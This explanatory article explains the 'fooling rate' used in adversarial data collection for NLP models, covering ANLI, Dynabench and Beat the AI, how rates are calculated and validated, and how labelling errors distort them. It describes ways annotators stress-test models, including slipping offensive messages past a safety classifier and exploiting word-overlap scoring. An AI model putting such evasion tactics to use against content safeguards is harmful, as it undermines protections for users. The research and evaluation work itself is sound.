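# How often annotators can fool a model, as a measure of its robustness

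## What does it mean to measure a model by how often people fool it?

The fooling rate measures how easily people can make a machine learning model give wrong answers. Annotators, usually paid crowdworkers, write examples and submit them to the model one at a time, trying to make it err. The fooling rate is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong. The measure developed in natural language processing, where researchers began building datasets this way in the late 2010s. They collected the examples that fooled a model, trained a new model on them, and had annotators try to fool the new one. Some researchers also proposed using the fooling rate to measure model quality, either alongside ordinary test scores or in place of them.

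*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) prints several attempts to fool a model. In one, the annotator received a short Wikipedia passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, which lists the media outlets he worked for before his assassination. The target label was "entailment", so the annotator had to write a statement that definitely follows from the passage but that the model would label as something else. The annotator wrote that another individual "laid waste to" Mora García. The model labelled the statement "neutral", meaning that the passage neither supports it nor rules it out. Two other people each labelled it "entailment", so the attempt counted as a real error by the model. The annotator guessed that the model had failed on the phrase "laid waste".

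That is an odd phrase for killing a man, since it usually describes armies destroying cities, so the model's mistake may be understandable. Another case was even harder to judge. The passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons, and the target label was "contradiction". The annotator wrote that melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model labelled this an entailment. One of the first two checkers agreed with the annotator, the other chose neutral, and a third broke the tie in the annotator's favour. Whether an annotator has fooled the model therefore depends on what other people accept as the right answer.

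### The tasks and the vocabulary

Both attempts come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call the text the context and the statement the hypothesis. The measure also developed on a second task, extractive question answering, in which a model must mark the words in a passage that answer a question. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works: the annotator writes a question and marks the correct answer, and the model counts as fooled if the words it picks overlap too little with the annotator's.

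The target model is the one annotators try to fool as they write. A round is one cycle of writing against a fixed target model, checking the results and retraining. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds to build their dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Their first target was Google's language model BERT-Large, which they had trained on the existing NLI datasets SNLI and MNLI. Annotators saw the probability the model gave to each label, and could revise and resubmit until they fooled it or ran out of tries. For the second round, the researchers switched to a stronger model, RoBERTa, and trained it on the older data plus everything from the first round, including the failed attempts. They trained several copies from different random starting points and gave annotators a randomly chosen copy at each turn, so that they couldn't rely on the quirks of a single copy. The third round repeated this with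 the second round's data added. This kind of procedure, in which the target model changes between rounds, is called dynamic adversarial data collection.

Nie and colleagues also held out a test set from every round, keeping its examples out of training and using them only to measure accuracy. Part of each set came from workers whose writing never entered the training data, to guard against models that merely learn the habits of particular writers. ANLI's test sets are adversarial, meaning they contain only examples that fooled the target model and that other people then confirmed. BERT-Large scored exactly 0% on the first one because of how the researchers built the set. An independent test set comes from people who wrote without any model in the loop, as the writers of SNLI did. The distinction matters because a model may improve on one kind of test set without improving on the other.

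Robustness, a looser term than fooling rate, roughly means in this literature that a model keeps giving right answers when the inputs differ from its training data, in particular when someone has chosen those inputs to cause a mistake. Much of the dispute is about whether the fooling rate measures robustness to unfamiliar inputs in general or only to inputs chosen to cause mistakes.

### Average accuracy and deliberate search

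The ordinary accuracy of a model f is the probability that f(x) = y for an example x, with correct answer y, drawn at random from a fixed source D. The test set is a sample from D, and the same sample is used for every model. When annotators try to fool f, they look at how it responds and adjust, so their examples come from a different source, A(f), which depends on the model. The fooling rate is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for an example drawn from A(f), so it is measured on different examples for each model.

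Kiela and colleagues justify the second approach by arguing that the worst case is far more interesting than the average case, since a system must handle the worst case if people rely on it in critical settings. The argument is reasonable, but the fooling rate is still an average. It records how often a particular group of people, searching with a particular amount of time and money, finds an error. Strictly, a worst-case measure would record whether any permitted input causes an error, and for every model discussed here, at least one clearly does.

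Deliberately searching for a model's errors can matter a great deal when the serious ones are rare. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost that they developed into a 2015 journal article, gives the example of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech on behalf of advertisers. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains hate speech and that the classifier gets 95% of each class right. (The paper has "95% error rate", but the arithmetic only works for accuracy.) A random sample of 20,000 pages then contains about 20 hateful ones, of which the classifier misses one. To find that page, a reviewer must look through all 20,000 and will see about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. Someone who looks specifically for hateful pages that the classifier might miss can do much better.

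### Why test scores stopped convincing people

By the late 2010s, the standard tests in language processing were quickly becoming too easy for models. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), models took about 18 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years on ImageNet, a set of photographs, and only about a year on GLUE, a suite of language tasks. GLUE's creators had described solving it as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". Models soon reached the top of the leaderboard for its harder successor, SuperGLUE, as well. Yet hardly anyone who worked with these models thought they understood language as well as people do.

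One explanation was that the datasets contained regularities that revealed the answers. In an early dataset of questions about pictures, "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many", so a system could do well on them without using the picture. NLI datasets had a similar problem. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI, it still got 71.8% of the SNLI test set right, with three labels to choose from. With the contexts as well, it got 92.6%. A model could therefore get a large part of the score without doing the task. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, and people tend to phrase contradictions differently from entailments (negation is one likely clue).

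High-scoring models also failed on simple new cases. Replacing a single word often broke an NLI system, and question-answering systems gave wrong answers when researchers added one sentence to the passage. An earlier model called InferSent scored under 15% on a set of NLI items built around antonyms.

Many researchers responded by writing special test sets for each weakness they knew of. Putting people in the loop was expected to reveal the weaknesses nobody had listed. Nie and colleagues reasoned that if a model depends on an accidental pattern, people will discover that they can fool it by breaking the pattern; their examples go into the next training set, and this continues until the pattern no longer helps. In the case of the pictures, a model that always answers "2" would be easy to fool. The ANLI results support this reasoning only in part. RoBERTa trained only on the hypotheses from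 SNLI and MNLI performed at about chance on ANLI. But when the training data included ANLI, the version without contexts scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the test sets of the second and third rounds, only slightly below the 48.9% and 44.4% of the version with contexts. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test sets, and concede that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses.

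### How the idea developed

*Beat the Machine* was an early attempt to pay people for finding a model's errors. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk submitted addresses of web pages that they thought the classifier would get wrong. In the first design they had to wait, sometimes for hours, to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers went for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them. Attenberg and colleagues then split the job into two tasks, one of which asked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as benign. They also tied the bonus, up to 50 cents, to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, because they wanted "unknown unknowns", cases where the model is confident but wrong. Ipeirotis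 told the NYU Center for Data Science in an interview that people are needed because machines implicitly assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand.

With the final design, 27% of the pages that workers submitted against the hate-speech classifier exposed an error. The usual quality check, which samples pages evenly across the range of the classifier's confidence, found errors in 9% of cases. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were over 25% and 16%. These percentages compare two ways of looking for errors in the same model, and nobody was yet using them to grade the model. Attenberg and colleagues also trained one new classifier on the cases the workers had found and another on the sampled cases, and neither did well on the other's cases. The workers were finding a different sort of error, and a model could presumably get better at one sort without getting better at the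 other, which might have made people hesitate to grade a model by these percentages.

A second origin of the method is computer security. In a 2016 programming contest called "Build it, break it, fix it", teams wrote secure software and attacked one another's work. A 2017 shared task, "Build It Break It", applied the format to language processing. Some teams of researchers built systems for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and other teams constructed examples to expose the systems' faults. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, replaced the expert breakers with crowdworkers and added retraining. Their model flagged offensive messages, which they defined as messages that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone one had just met online. Workers could score up to five points by getting offensive messages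 past the model, with two tries for each point.

The first model did fairly well on its own test set of Wikipedia comments, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 83% on the offensive class. Workers still fooled it easily, averaging 4.56 points out of five. After two rounds of retraining, their average fell to 1.6. The messages that fooled the model also differed from those people wrote when they weren't trying to fool one. In samples of 100, 13% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity and none of the adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Dinan and colleagues then let workers write their message as a reply within a conversation. The average score rose to 2.89, even after a third round of adversarial training, because a remark that is harmless alone can be cruel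 as a reply.

ANLI followed within months and applied the method at a much larger scale, with about 163,000 training examples. In September 2020 Facebook's AI laboratory, now Meta's, opened Dynabench, a web platform where anyone could try to fool current models and see the result immediately. It started with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Kiela and colleagues offered the error rate, previously a by-product of data collection, as a concrete metric of how well systems perform with people.

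### Two versions of the claim

Meta AI made the boldest claim for this measure when it launched Dynabench, writing that how easily people can fool a system is "a better indicator of a model's quality than current static benchmarks provide". It compared a static benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. It gave the example of a restaurant review in which the writer calls the tacos "to die for" and then says it "stinks" that they cannot return soon. A model that classifies this as a complaint has misread a review that any human reader would understand. Meta AI also expected the metric to reflect how models perform with people outside the laboratory.

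Nie and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that a lower error rate means a better model if annotator quality and context difficulty stay the same. This only concerns ranking models under equal conditions, so someone could accept it and still think a good static test set is more informative. These conditions are also hard to meet. In ANLI's third round, the researchers added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages. The overall error rate rose slightly even though the target model was stronger, while the rate on Wikipedia passages alone kept falling.

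Meta AI's version needs more evidence because it is about situations in which nobody is trying to fool the model, as with most restaurant reviews. Kiela and colleagues grant that text written by crowdworkers to beat a model is likely to be unnatural. They also advise testing models on all earlier rounds and on any good static test set, which is more cautious than the announcement. Neither version defines "better". If it means only "harder for these annotators to fool", the claim is true by definition. The claim can be tested if "better" refers to a result obtained separately, such as accuracy on an independent test set. The test is then whether models that are harder to fool also score higher on that set.

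## How is the fooling rate calculated?

The fooling rate is the number of times annotators fooled the model divided by the number of times they tried. The number of tries depends on the rules the annotators work under, and the number of successes depends on how the researchers compare the model's answer with the annotator's. Published rates differ on both points, and researchers don't always state which rules and comparison they used.

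### The protocol for Adversarial NLI

Each job in ANLI consisted of one context and one target label. Nie and colleagues gave the labels plainer names for the workers, such as "definitely correct" for entailment. Workers saw the model's label probabilities after each attempt, so they could learn even from a failed one. For example, if rewording a contradiction lowered the model's probability for that label from 95% to 60%, the worker was closer to fooling the model.

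The job ended with the first success, or after 5 tries in the first round and 10 in the second and third. Other people checked the successful hypotheses, and the writer earned a bonus for each one they confirmed. Without this check, the easiest way to earn the bonus would have been to write a hypothesis that didn't fit the target label, since a good model would then disagree with the target. Base pay rose each round as the job became harder.

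If a worker fails four times and fools the model on the fifth try, the numerator of the fooling rate goes up by one and the denominator by five.

### The protocol for question answering

In extractive question answering, unlike NLI, a model's answer can be nearly right. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) therefore had to decide how much the model's answer must differ from the annotator's before the model counts as fooled.

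Their workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and a program compared the worker's answer with the model's by word-overlap F1. This score combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are also in the human answer, with recall R, the share of the human answer's words that the model also marked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score above 40% counted as a win for the model. If the human answer is "New York" and the model's is "New York City", then P = 2/3, R = 1 and F1 = 80%, so the model wins. Bartolo and colleagues set the threshold after some initial experiments, so that acceptable variants like this one would not count as errors. Some acceptable variants still count as errors. If the human marks one word and the model marks a five-word phrase that contains it, then P = 1/5, R = 1 and F1 = 33%, so the model counts as fooled. A higher threshold would raise the same model's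 fooling rate on the same questions.

The worker repeated this until a question fooled the model. Each task paid $2.00 and asked for up to five questions that fooled the model, and Bartolo and colleagues mention no limit on the number of tries. Workers fooled BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. These rates were apparently calculated before anyone else had checked the questions. The dataset includes only questions that fooled the model, so readers can't recompute these rates from it.

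### Claimed and validated rates

Let N be the number of attempts, W the number of attempts on which the model's answer differs from the annotator's, and V the number of those disagreements in which other people side with the annotator. Then:

claimed fooling rate = W / N

validated fooling rate = V / N

Across ANLI's three rounds combined, the claimed rate was 18.54% and the validated rate was 9.52%, so checkers did not confirm almost half of the apparent successes. Nie and colleagues label the 18.54% "unverified", but it covers every disagreement between model and writer, including those that the checkers confirmed. Kiela and colleagues call V / N the validated model error rate (vMER) and define it as the number of validated model errors divided by the total number of examples.

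Arguably, an attempt that the checkers reject because its label is wrong wasn't a proper attempt and should be left out of the denominator. The rate is then V / (N − W + V), which for ANLI would be 10.5% instead of 9.5%. The difference grows with the share of attempts that the checkers reject.

Bartolo and other researchers were the first to compare models explicitly by vMER, in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). They describe it in words as the percentage of validated examples that the model gets wrong, which suggests the smaller denominator. Yet when they average the rate over annotators, their formula divides by each annotator's number of examples:

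mvMER = (1/n) × Σ (Vᵢ / Nᵢ)

Here n is the number of annotators, and Vᵢ and Nᵢ are the numbers of validated errors and examples for annotator i. The extra "m" stands for "macro-averaged", meaning that every annotator has the same weight, however many questions they wrote. Against one model, 32 annotators wrote 820 questions, and the pooled vMER was 6.7% while the average over annotators was 8.8%, so the people who wrote more questions must have tended to fool the model less often. For another model, the pooled figure was slightly higher than the average (21.4% against 20.7%).

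### What a limit on retries does

Assume for simplicity that each attempt on a context fools the model with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts, and that the worker stops at the first success or after K attempts. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of fooling the model at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

This is the fooling rate per context. Strictly, it is the rate per job, because ANLI used each of its 10,776 contexts for several jobs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the model (p = 0.1), the rate is 41% with a cap of 5 attempts and 65% with a cap of 10. A reader could easily think that a model fooled on 65% of contexts is much weaker than one fooled on 10% of attempts, though both figures may describe the same experiment.

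The rate per attempt can depend on the cap too. A worker makes attempt number k only if the previous k − 1 attempts all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these probabilities for k = 1 to K gives the expected number of attempts on a context:

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(K−1) = [1 − (1 − p)^K] / p

The pooled rate is the expected number of successes over all contexts divided by the expected number of attempts. If p is the same for every context, this is exactly p and the cap makes no difference. But some passages offer more material for a trick than others. Take 100 contexts, of which 50 are easy, with p = 0.5, and 50 are hard, with p = 0.05. The two formulas then give these expected numbers:

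| | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on easy contexts | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Successes on hard contexts | 11.3 | 20.1 |
| Attempts on easy contexts | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| Attempts on hard contexts | 226.2 | 401.3 |
| Successes per context | 59.7% | 70.0% |
| Successes per attempt | 18.5% | 14.0% |

Doubling the cap adds only three attempts on the easy contexts, because workers have nearly always succeeded there by the fifth try, but it adds 175 on the hard contexts, where one attempt in twenty succeeds. The rate per attempt therefore falls by about a quarter, which makes the model look harder to fool, while the rate per context rises, which makes it look easier. The rate per attempt would be 27.5% with a single attempt per context and 9.1% with no cap, which seems to have been the rule in *Beat the AI*.

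In ANLI, Nie and colleagues raised the cap from 5 to 10 between the first and second rounds and also replaced the target model with a stronger one. Some of the fall in the error rate between those rounds may therefore come from the higher cap. How much depends on how unevenly difficulty was spread over the contexts, which can't be determined from the published rates. Real attempts aren't independent either. Workers learn from the probabilities on the screen, so a fifth try may be more likely to succeed than a first, or less likely if the worker is running out of ideas.

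One remedy is to have annotators make a fixed number of attempts whether or not they succeed. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, workers had to ask the model five questions, at $0.20 each, and earned another $0.50 for every validated model error. The researchers contrast this with *Beat the AI*, where workers could not submit until they had fooled the model a certain number of times, and they consider the newer design better suited to evaluating models. The newer design relies on the bonus to motivate workers, since they earn $1 for asking five questions even if they make little effort to fool the model.

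### Tries and time

Some researchers also measure how much effort a success takes. For ANLI as a whole, Nie and colleagues report a mean of 5.7 tries (median 3) and 283 seconds (median 156) per success. They recommend both measures for judging models, since annotators should need more tries and more time to fool a better model.

It isn't clear what the paper counts as tries. Its text defines them as the attempts on each context until the model errs or the worker reaches the limit. That can't be right if every attempt counts as an example, because 5.7 attempts per context, of which 18.54% succeed, would give 5.7 × 0.1854 = 1.06 successes per context, but a job ends at the first one. The heading in the paper's table is instead tries per verified example, which would leave out the jobs that failed. This is barely possible. For the Wikipedia contexts in the third round, the median was 5 and the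 mean 7.4, with a limit of 10. Half of the values are then at most 5 and the rest at most 10, so the mean cannot exceed 7.5, and nearly all of these successes would have had to come on exactly the fifth or the tenth try. Perhaps the count continued from one context to the next until the worker fooled the model. The mean for the whole dataset would then be about 1/0.1854 = 5.4, which is close to 5.7.

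Time is easier to interpret. The average time per validated success is the total time divided by V, which is the same as the average time per attempt divided by the validated fooling rate. It therefore rises if fewer attempts succeed, and also if annotators think longer about each one. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, used it to compare ways of collecting data. In their baseline, workers tried to fool a strong question-answering model but could also submit questions that it answered correctly. The median time per question was 61.5 seconds, the vMER was 1.86%, and a validated success took 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes. (Dividing 61.5 seconds by 0.0186 gives only 3,306 seconds. A minority of very slow questions could account for the gap, because they raise the mean but hardly affect the median.)

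In the same experiment, another group of workers wrote ordinary questions without trying to fool the model. The model got 0.63% of those wrong, or one error per 11,537 seconds. So the fooling rate is above zero even when workers aren't trying to fool the model, and the adversarial workers' rate was about three times as high.

Time and success rates can also give different rankings of how hard models are to fool. In *Beat the AI*, a task took 722 seconds on average against BERT and 686 seconds against RoBERTa, although workers succeeded less often against RoBERTa. They must have spent less time on each attempt, perhaps because they had more practice by then. Money is a cruder measure of the same effort, since researchers also pay for failed attempts and checking. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of an ANLI example at close to $1.00, about twice that of an SNLI example.

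### Two rates for the same dataset

Two papers report different validated fooling rates for NLI on almost the same data. Nie and colleagues report a pooled rate of 9.52% for the 169,265 examples in ANLI's three rounds. In their overview of Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues report a validated fooling rate (vMER) of 33.24% for NLI, with four rounds and 170,294 examples. The fourth round had only just begun and accounts for the 1,029 extra examples.

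The 1,029 new examples cannot have raised the rate from 9.52% to 33.24%. A rate of 9.52% on 169,265 examples means about 16,100 validated errors. If all the new examples were validated errors, the total would be about 17,100, or 10.1% of all examples. A rate of 33.24% would require about 56,600. The two figures therefore can't measure the same thing. Kiela and colleagues mention earlier in the same paper that the validated error rate in ANLI's later rounds had dropped below one in ten.

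The most likely explanation is that Kiela and colleagues' vMER covers only the newest round. If 342 of the 1,029 new examples were validated errors, the rate would round to 33.24%. The question answering figures also support this. Kiela and colleagues list 36,406 examples and a vMER of 33.74%, but 36,000 of these come from *Beat the AI* and all of those fooled a model, so the rate over the whole set would be far higher. If 137 of the other 406, newer examples were validated errors, the rate would round to 33.74%. Either match could be a coincidence, since about 10% of all percentages with two decimals can be written as a whole number out of 1,029, and about 4% as a whole number out of 406. The chance of both matching by coincidence is roughly one in 240, so the explanation is probably right, but Kiela and colleagues don't mention any restriction to the newest round, and their definition refers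 to the total number of examples.

The explanation matters because the Dynabench paper takes these rates as clear evidence that language processing is "far from solved". If the explanation is right, the figures for NLI and question answering rest on 342 and 137 errors from rounds that had barely started. The jump from 9.52% to 33.24% also would not mean that models had become easier to fool, because the fourth NLI round had new passages, two different model architectures in the loop and possibly a different mix of annotators, since Dynabench was open to volunteers.

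Sentiment analysis has a similar mismatch with a different cause. Kiela and colleagues list 19,975 examples and a vMER of 35.00%. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a round with exactly 19,975 sentences, in which workers fooled the model only about 19% of the time. The difference may lie in what counts as an error. Five people labelled each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, but the model could not answer "mixed". A majority chose "mixed" for 3,334 sentences, or 17%. *DynaSent* seems to leave these out of its rate, as it does in the previous round. Counting them as errors would raise the rate to about 36%, which is close to 35.00% but does not match it.

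For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues report a vMER of 43.90% and 41,255 examples from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). About 15,000 of these are small edits of earlier entries that reverse the correct label, for instance by changing the target of an insult from a minority to the local council. Annotators made these edits offline, without seeing how a model responded, so the edits don't count as attempts to fool it, and a rate that includes them in the denominator isn't a fooling rate in the usual sense. Kiela and colleagues don't say whether the 43.90% includes them. They warn against comparing the rates of different tasks because the interfaces and target models differ. The denominators may well differ too.

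## How are successful foolings checked, and what do labelling errors do to the rate?

When the writer and the model disagree, the writer may be wrong, and a correct answer is then counted as a model error. According to one ANLI passage, Kota Ramakrishna Karanth was an Indian lawyer and politician and the elder brother of a novelist. A worker wrote that Karanth had a brother who was a novelist and a politician, and intended this as neutral because the passage doesn't say whether the brother went into politics. The model chose entailment. The first and third checkers agreed with the writer and the second agreed with the model, so the attempt counts as a validated error. The second checker had apparently made the same mistake as the model, and writers make such mistakes too.

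A check should remove these false foolings and keep the real ones. No rule does both perfectly, and the rules researchers have chosen vary widely in strictness.

### Three rules for checking

In ANLI, an example counted as a validated model error only if two people besides the writer agreed with the writer's label. If two checkers overruled the writer by agreeing on a different label, Nie and colleagues added the example to the training data but did not count it as a validated error. They discarded examples on which the checkers reached no agreement. Since NLI has three labels, the checkers' label may match neither the writer's nor the model's. The model was also wrong in such cases, but the validated rate doesn't seem to include them.

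Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used a stricter rule in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, which compares 20 rounds of NLI data collected with and without a model in the loop. Three workers labelled each example without seeing the writer's label. If they didn't all agree, two more workers labelled it, and the example was kept only if four of the five chose the same label. The researchers also removed examples that more than one worker flagged as spam or badly ungrammatical. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label because people often disagree about which applies.

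*Beat the AI* had the most lenient rule. Bartolo and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three checkers gave an answer that matched the writer's. They applied this rule only to the validation and test sets. They also dropped all the work of any writer if fewer than half of that writer's questions passed.

To compare the rules, suppose that each checker independently gives the writer's label with probability q. The chance that the example passes is then:

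ANLI: q² + 2q²(1 − q)

Wallace and colleagues: q³ + 3q⁴(1 − q)

*Beat the AI*: 1 − (1 − q)³

In the first formula, q² is the chance that both checkers agree with the writer, and the other term is the chance that they split and the third checker agrees with the writer. The table applies the formulas to a clear example and a hard example, both correctly labelled, and to an example with a wrong label that one checker in five would also choose.

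| Chance of passing | Clear, correct (q = 0.9) | Hard, correct (q = 0.6) | Wrong label (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 97% | 65% | 10% |
| Wallace and colleagues | 93% | 37% | 1% |
| *Beat the AI* | 99.9% | 94% | 49% |

The strict rule lets almost no wrong labels through but loses most of the hard examples, while the lenient rule keeps the hard examples along with half of the wrong labels. That share is probably too high for *Beat the AI*, because two people are less likely to mark the same wrong words in a passage than to pick the same wrong label out of three. Still, the same model could have quite different validated fooling rates under the two rules.

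### How much the checks remove

The checkers for ANLI confirmed 62% of the claimed errors in the first round and about half in the later ones.

| | Claimed rate | Validated rate | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| Human-Adversarial VQA | 43.71% | 37.69% | 86% |

Between the first two rounds, the validated rate fell by 56% but the claimed rate fell by only 44%, so comparing claimed rates would underestimate the change. We would expect this gap if the target model improved while writers kept making mistakes at roughly the same rate. As the model's errors became rarer, the writers' mistakes would make up a larger share of the disagreements.

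The last row comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), workers asked 75,669 questions and reported when the model's answer was wrong. Two checkers then saw the picture, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct, with a third to break ties. They also judged whether the question was valid, meaning that the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. Of 33,074 claimed errors, 28,522 passed these checks. Part of the difference from ANLI may be that these checkers only had to agree that the model was wrong, while ANLI's had to agree on the right label.

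Ten other people then answered each of the surviving questions. The target model scored 10.33% on the test set, although it should have scored about zero because every question had supposedly fooled it. It scored only 0.1% on questions where all ten people gave the same answer, so nearly all of its score came from questions on which people differed and some presumably gave the model's answer. Most of the 28,522 errors seem clear, but a noticeable minority are errors only according to some people.

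In *Beat the AI*, the share of questions that passed validation fell as the target model got stronger, from 87.95% against BiDAF to 85.41% against BERT and 82.63% against RoBERTa. Multiplying these shares by the claimed fooling rates gives validated rates of roughly 52%, 40% and 36%. The models stay in the same order, and the relative gaps between them widen slightly.

These checks only look at claimed errors, so they can't correct a claimed rate that is too low. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions on Dynabench, which uses the same 40% word-overlap threshold as *Beat the AI*. When asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the right answer was a sequel to it. The two answers overlap by about 73%, so the platform marked the model correct.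 By their own count, the platform missed 10 real foolings and recorded 2 false ones, and correcting these would raise the rate from 47% to 55%. They were judging their own work, but the examples they print are convincing. They also exploited the overlap scoring by asking for the "full location" of a plot, because the model preferred short answers.

### The error floor

Let e be the share of attempts on which the model really errs, and r the share of these errors that the checkers wrongly reject. Let m be the share of attempts that the writer mislabelled and the model got right, and a the share of these that the checkers wrongly accept. Then:

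validated fooling rate = e(1 − r) + ma

The second term is a floor, because it stays in place however good the model becomes. Suppose that m is 5%, that checkers accept a fifth of these cases and that they never reject a real error. False foolings then add one percentage point to the rate:

| Real error rate | Claimed rate | Validated rate | False share of validated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 24% | 20% | 5% |
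| 1% | 6% | 2% | 50% |

The extra point from labelling errors hardly matters when the validated rate is 20%, but it makes up half of a 2% rate. If a new model halved the real error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the validated rate would fall only from 2% to 1.5%. Some published rates are this low. The strong question-answering model in *Models in the Loop* had a validated rate of 1.86%, and one point of labelling errors would account for more than half of it.

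The floor in ANLI was probably low. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) reports that a linguist with ten years' experience reviewed all 3,200 examples in the development sets, which contain only validated errors. The linguist disagreed with the label in 3.3% of cases in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third. The validated rate in the second round was 8.07%, so the disputed labels would account for about 0.2 percentage points of it. The checkers had rejected claims amounting to 8.5% of attempts in that round. If all those rejections were right, the checkers let through only about one mislabelled attempt in forty; if half were wrong, about one in twenty. Both are far below the one in five assumed above.

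This estimate may be too favourable. The linguist was tagging the kinds of reasoning that led to each label, presumably with the label in view, and people find fewer mistakes when they have already seen an answer than when they must work it out themselves. Stricter methods can find more errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a correction of FOLIO, an NLI dataset that includes translations into formal logic, so a program can test whether each conclusion follows. The correction changed 8.4% of the labels, even though FOLIO was not written to fool a model.

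Labelling errors are a bigger problem when researchers select examples that models fail on. If a question's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so the question easily passes the selection. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions whose organisers screened out those that leading models could already answer, seems to have this problem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of the questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the questions whose wording or answer had been changed, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. This gain may be partly inflated, because the reviewers used answers from leading models to help find and repair the faults. Even so, many of the models' original "errors" were evidently errors in the questions or the key.

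### Valid examples that the checkers reject

The checkers may also reject a real error because they find the example too hard, which makes the model look better than it is. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their check inevitably discards some valid questions. Their questions became harder for people as the target model got stronger. A randomly chosen checker had a word-overlap score of 78.5% on the test questions written against BiDAF, 76.9% on those against BERT and 73.7% on those against RoBERTa.

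The loss is therefore likely to grow as models improve, because the errors that remain are the ones people find hard too. Suppose that one model errs on 20% of attempts, all clear cases (q = 0.9), and that a better model errs on 10%, all hard cases (q = 0.6). ANLI's rule would give validated rates of 19.4% and 6.5%, and the rule of Wallace and colleagues would give 18.5% and 3.7%. The real error rate has halved, but it appears to have fallen by two thirds under the first rule and by four fifths under the second. This exaggerates progress, which is the opposite of what the error floor does. Which effect is larger depends on the checkers and can't be determined from the validated rate.

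Wallace and colleagues provide some evidence on how many examples a strict check removes. They collected 11,000 hypotheses under each of three conditions and had workers check all of them, including those the model got right.

| | Survived checking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No model in the loop | 7,684 | 69.9% |
| Fixed target model | 7,102 | 64.6% |
| Target model updated each round | 6,911 | 62.8% |

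Three in ten examples failed the check even when the writers weren't trying to fool a model, so most of the loss has little to do with adversarial writing. Working against a model raised the failure rate by another five to seven percentage points. Those extra failures could be valid examples that were too hard for the checkers or examples that the writers got wrong, and the totals are consistent with both.

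The strict rule alone can't explain the losses. For a separate test set, the same researchers and some colleagues carefully wrote 1,000 examples, and only 21 failed a check by 15 workers. On the rest, a single worker gave the right label 93.2% of the time. If that held for every example, about 96% would pass the rule of three out of three or four out of five. Only 63% to 70% of the crowdworkers' examples passed, so many of them must have been wrong, unclear or much harder than the researchers' examples. To find out which, experts would have to check a sample of the rejected examples. This would cost little compared with collecting the data, and it would give an estimate of r.

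### When people reasonably disagree

Some examples have no single right label. An ANLI passage says that a man gave "all the information he felt comfortable sharing" in a survey, and the hypothesis says that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers labelled this a contradiction, because in conversation "some" suggests "not all". The model labelled it an entailment, and a logician would agree, since anyone who gives all of the information also gives some of it. The example counts as a unanimously validated model error, even though the model's answer is defensible.

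Williams and colleagues found that more than one label was appropriate for about 3% of the examples. For instance, whether the 2012 film *Henry V* "is 7 years old this year" depends on when the writer wrote the statement. They also tagged some examples as debatable, often because these involved opinions. That tag was three times as common in the third round as in the first. The third round's more varied passages may explain the increase, but writers who look for a model's weak points may also drift towards cases that people find debatable.

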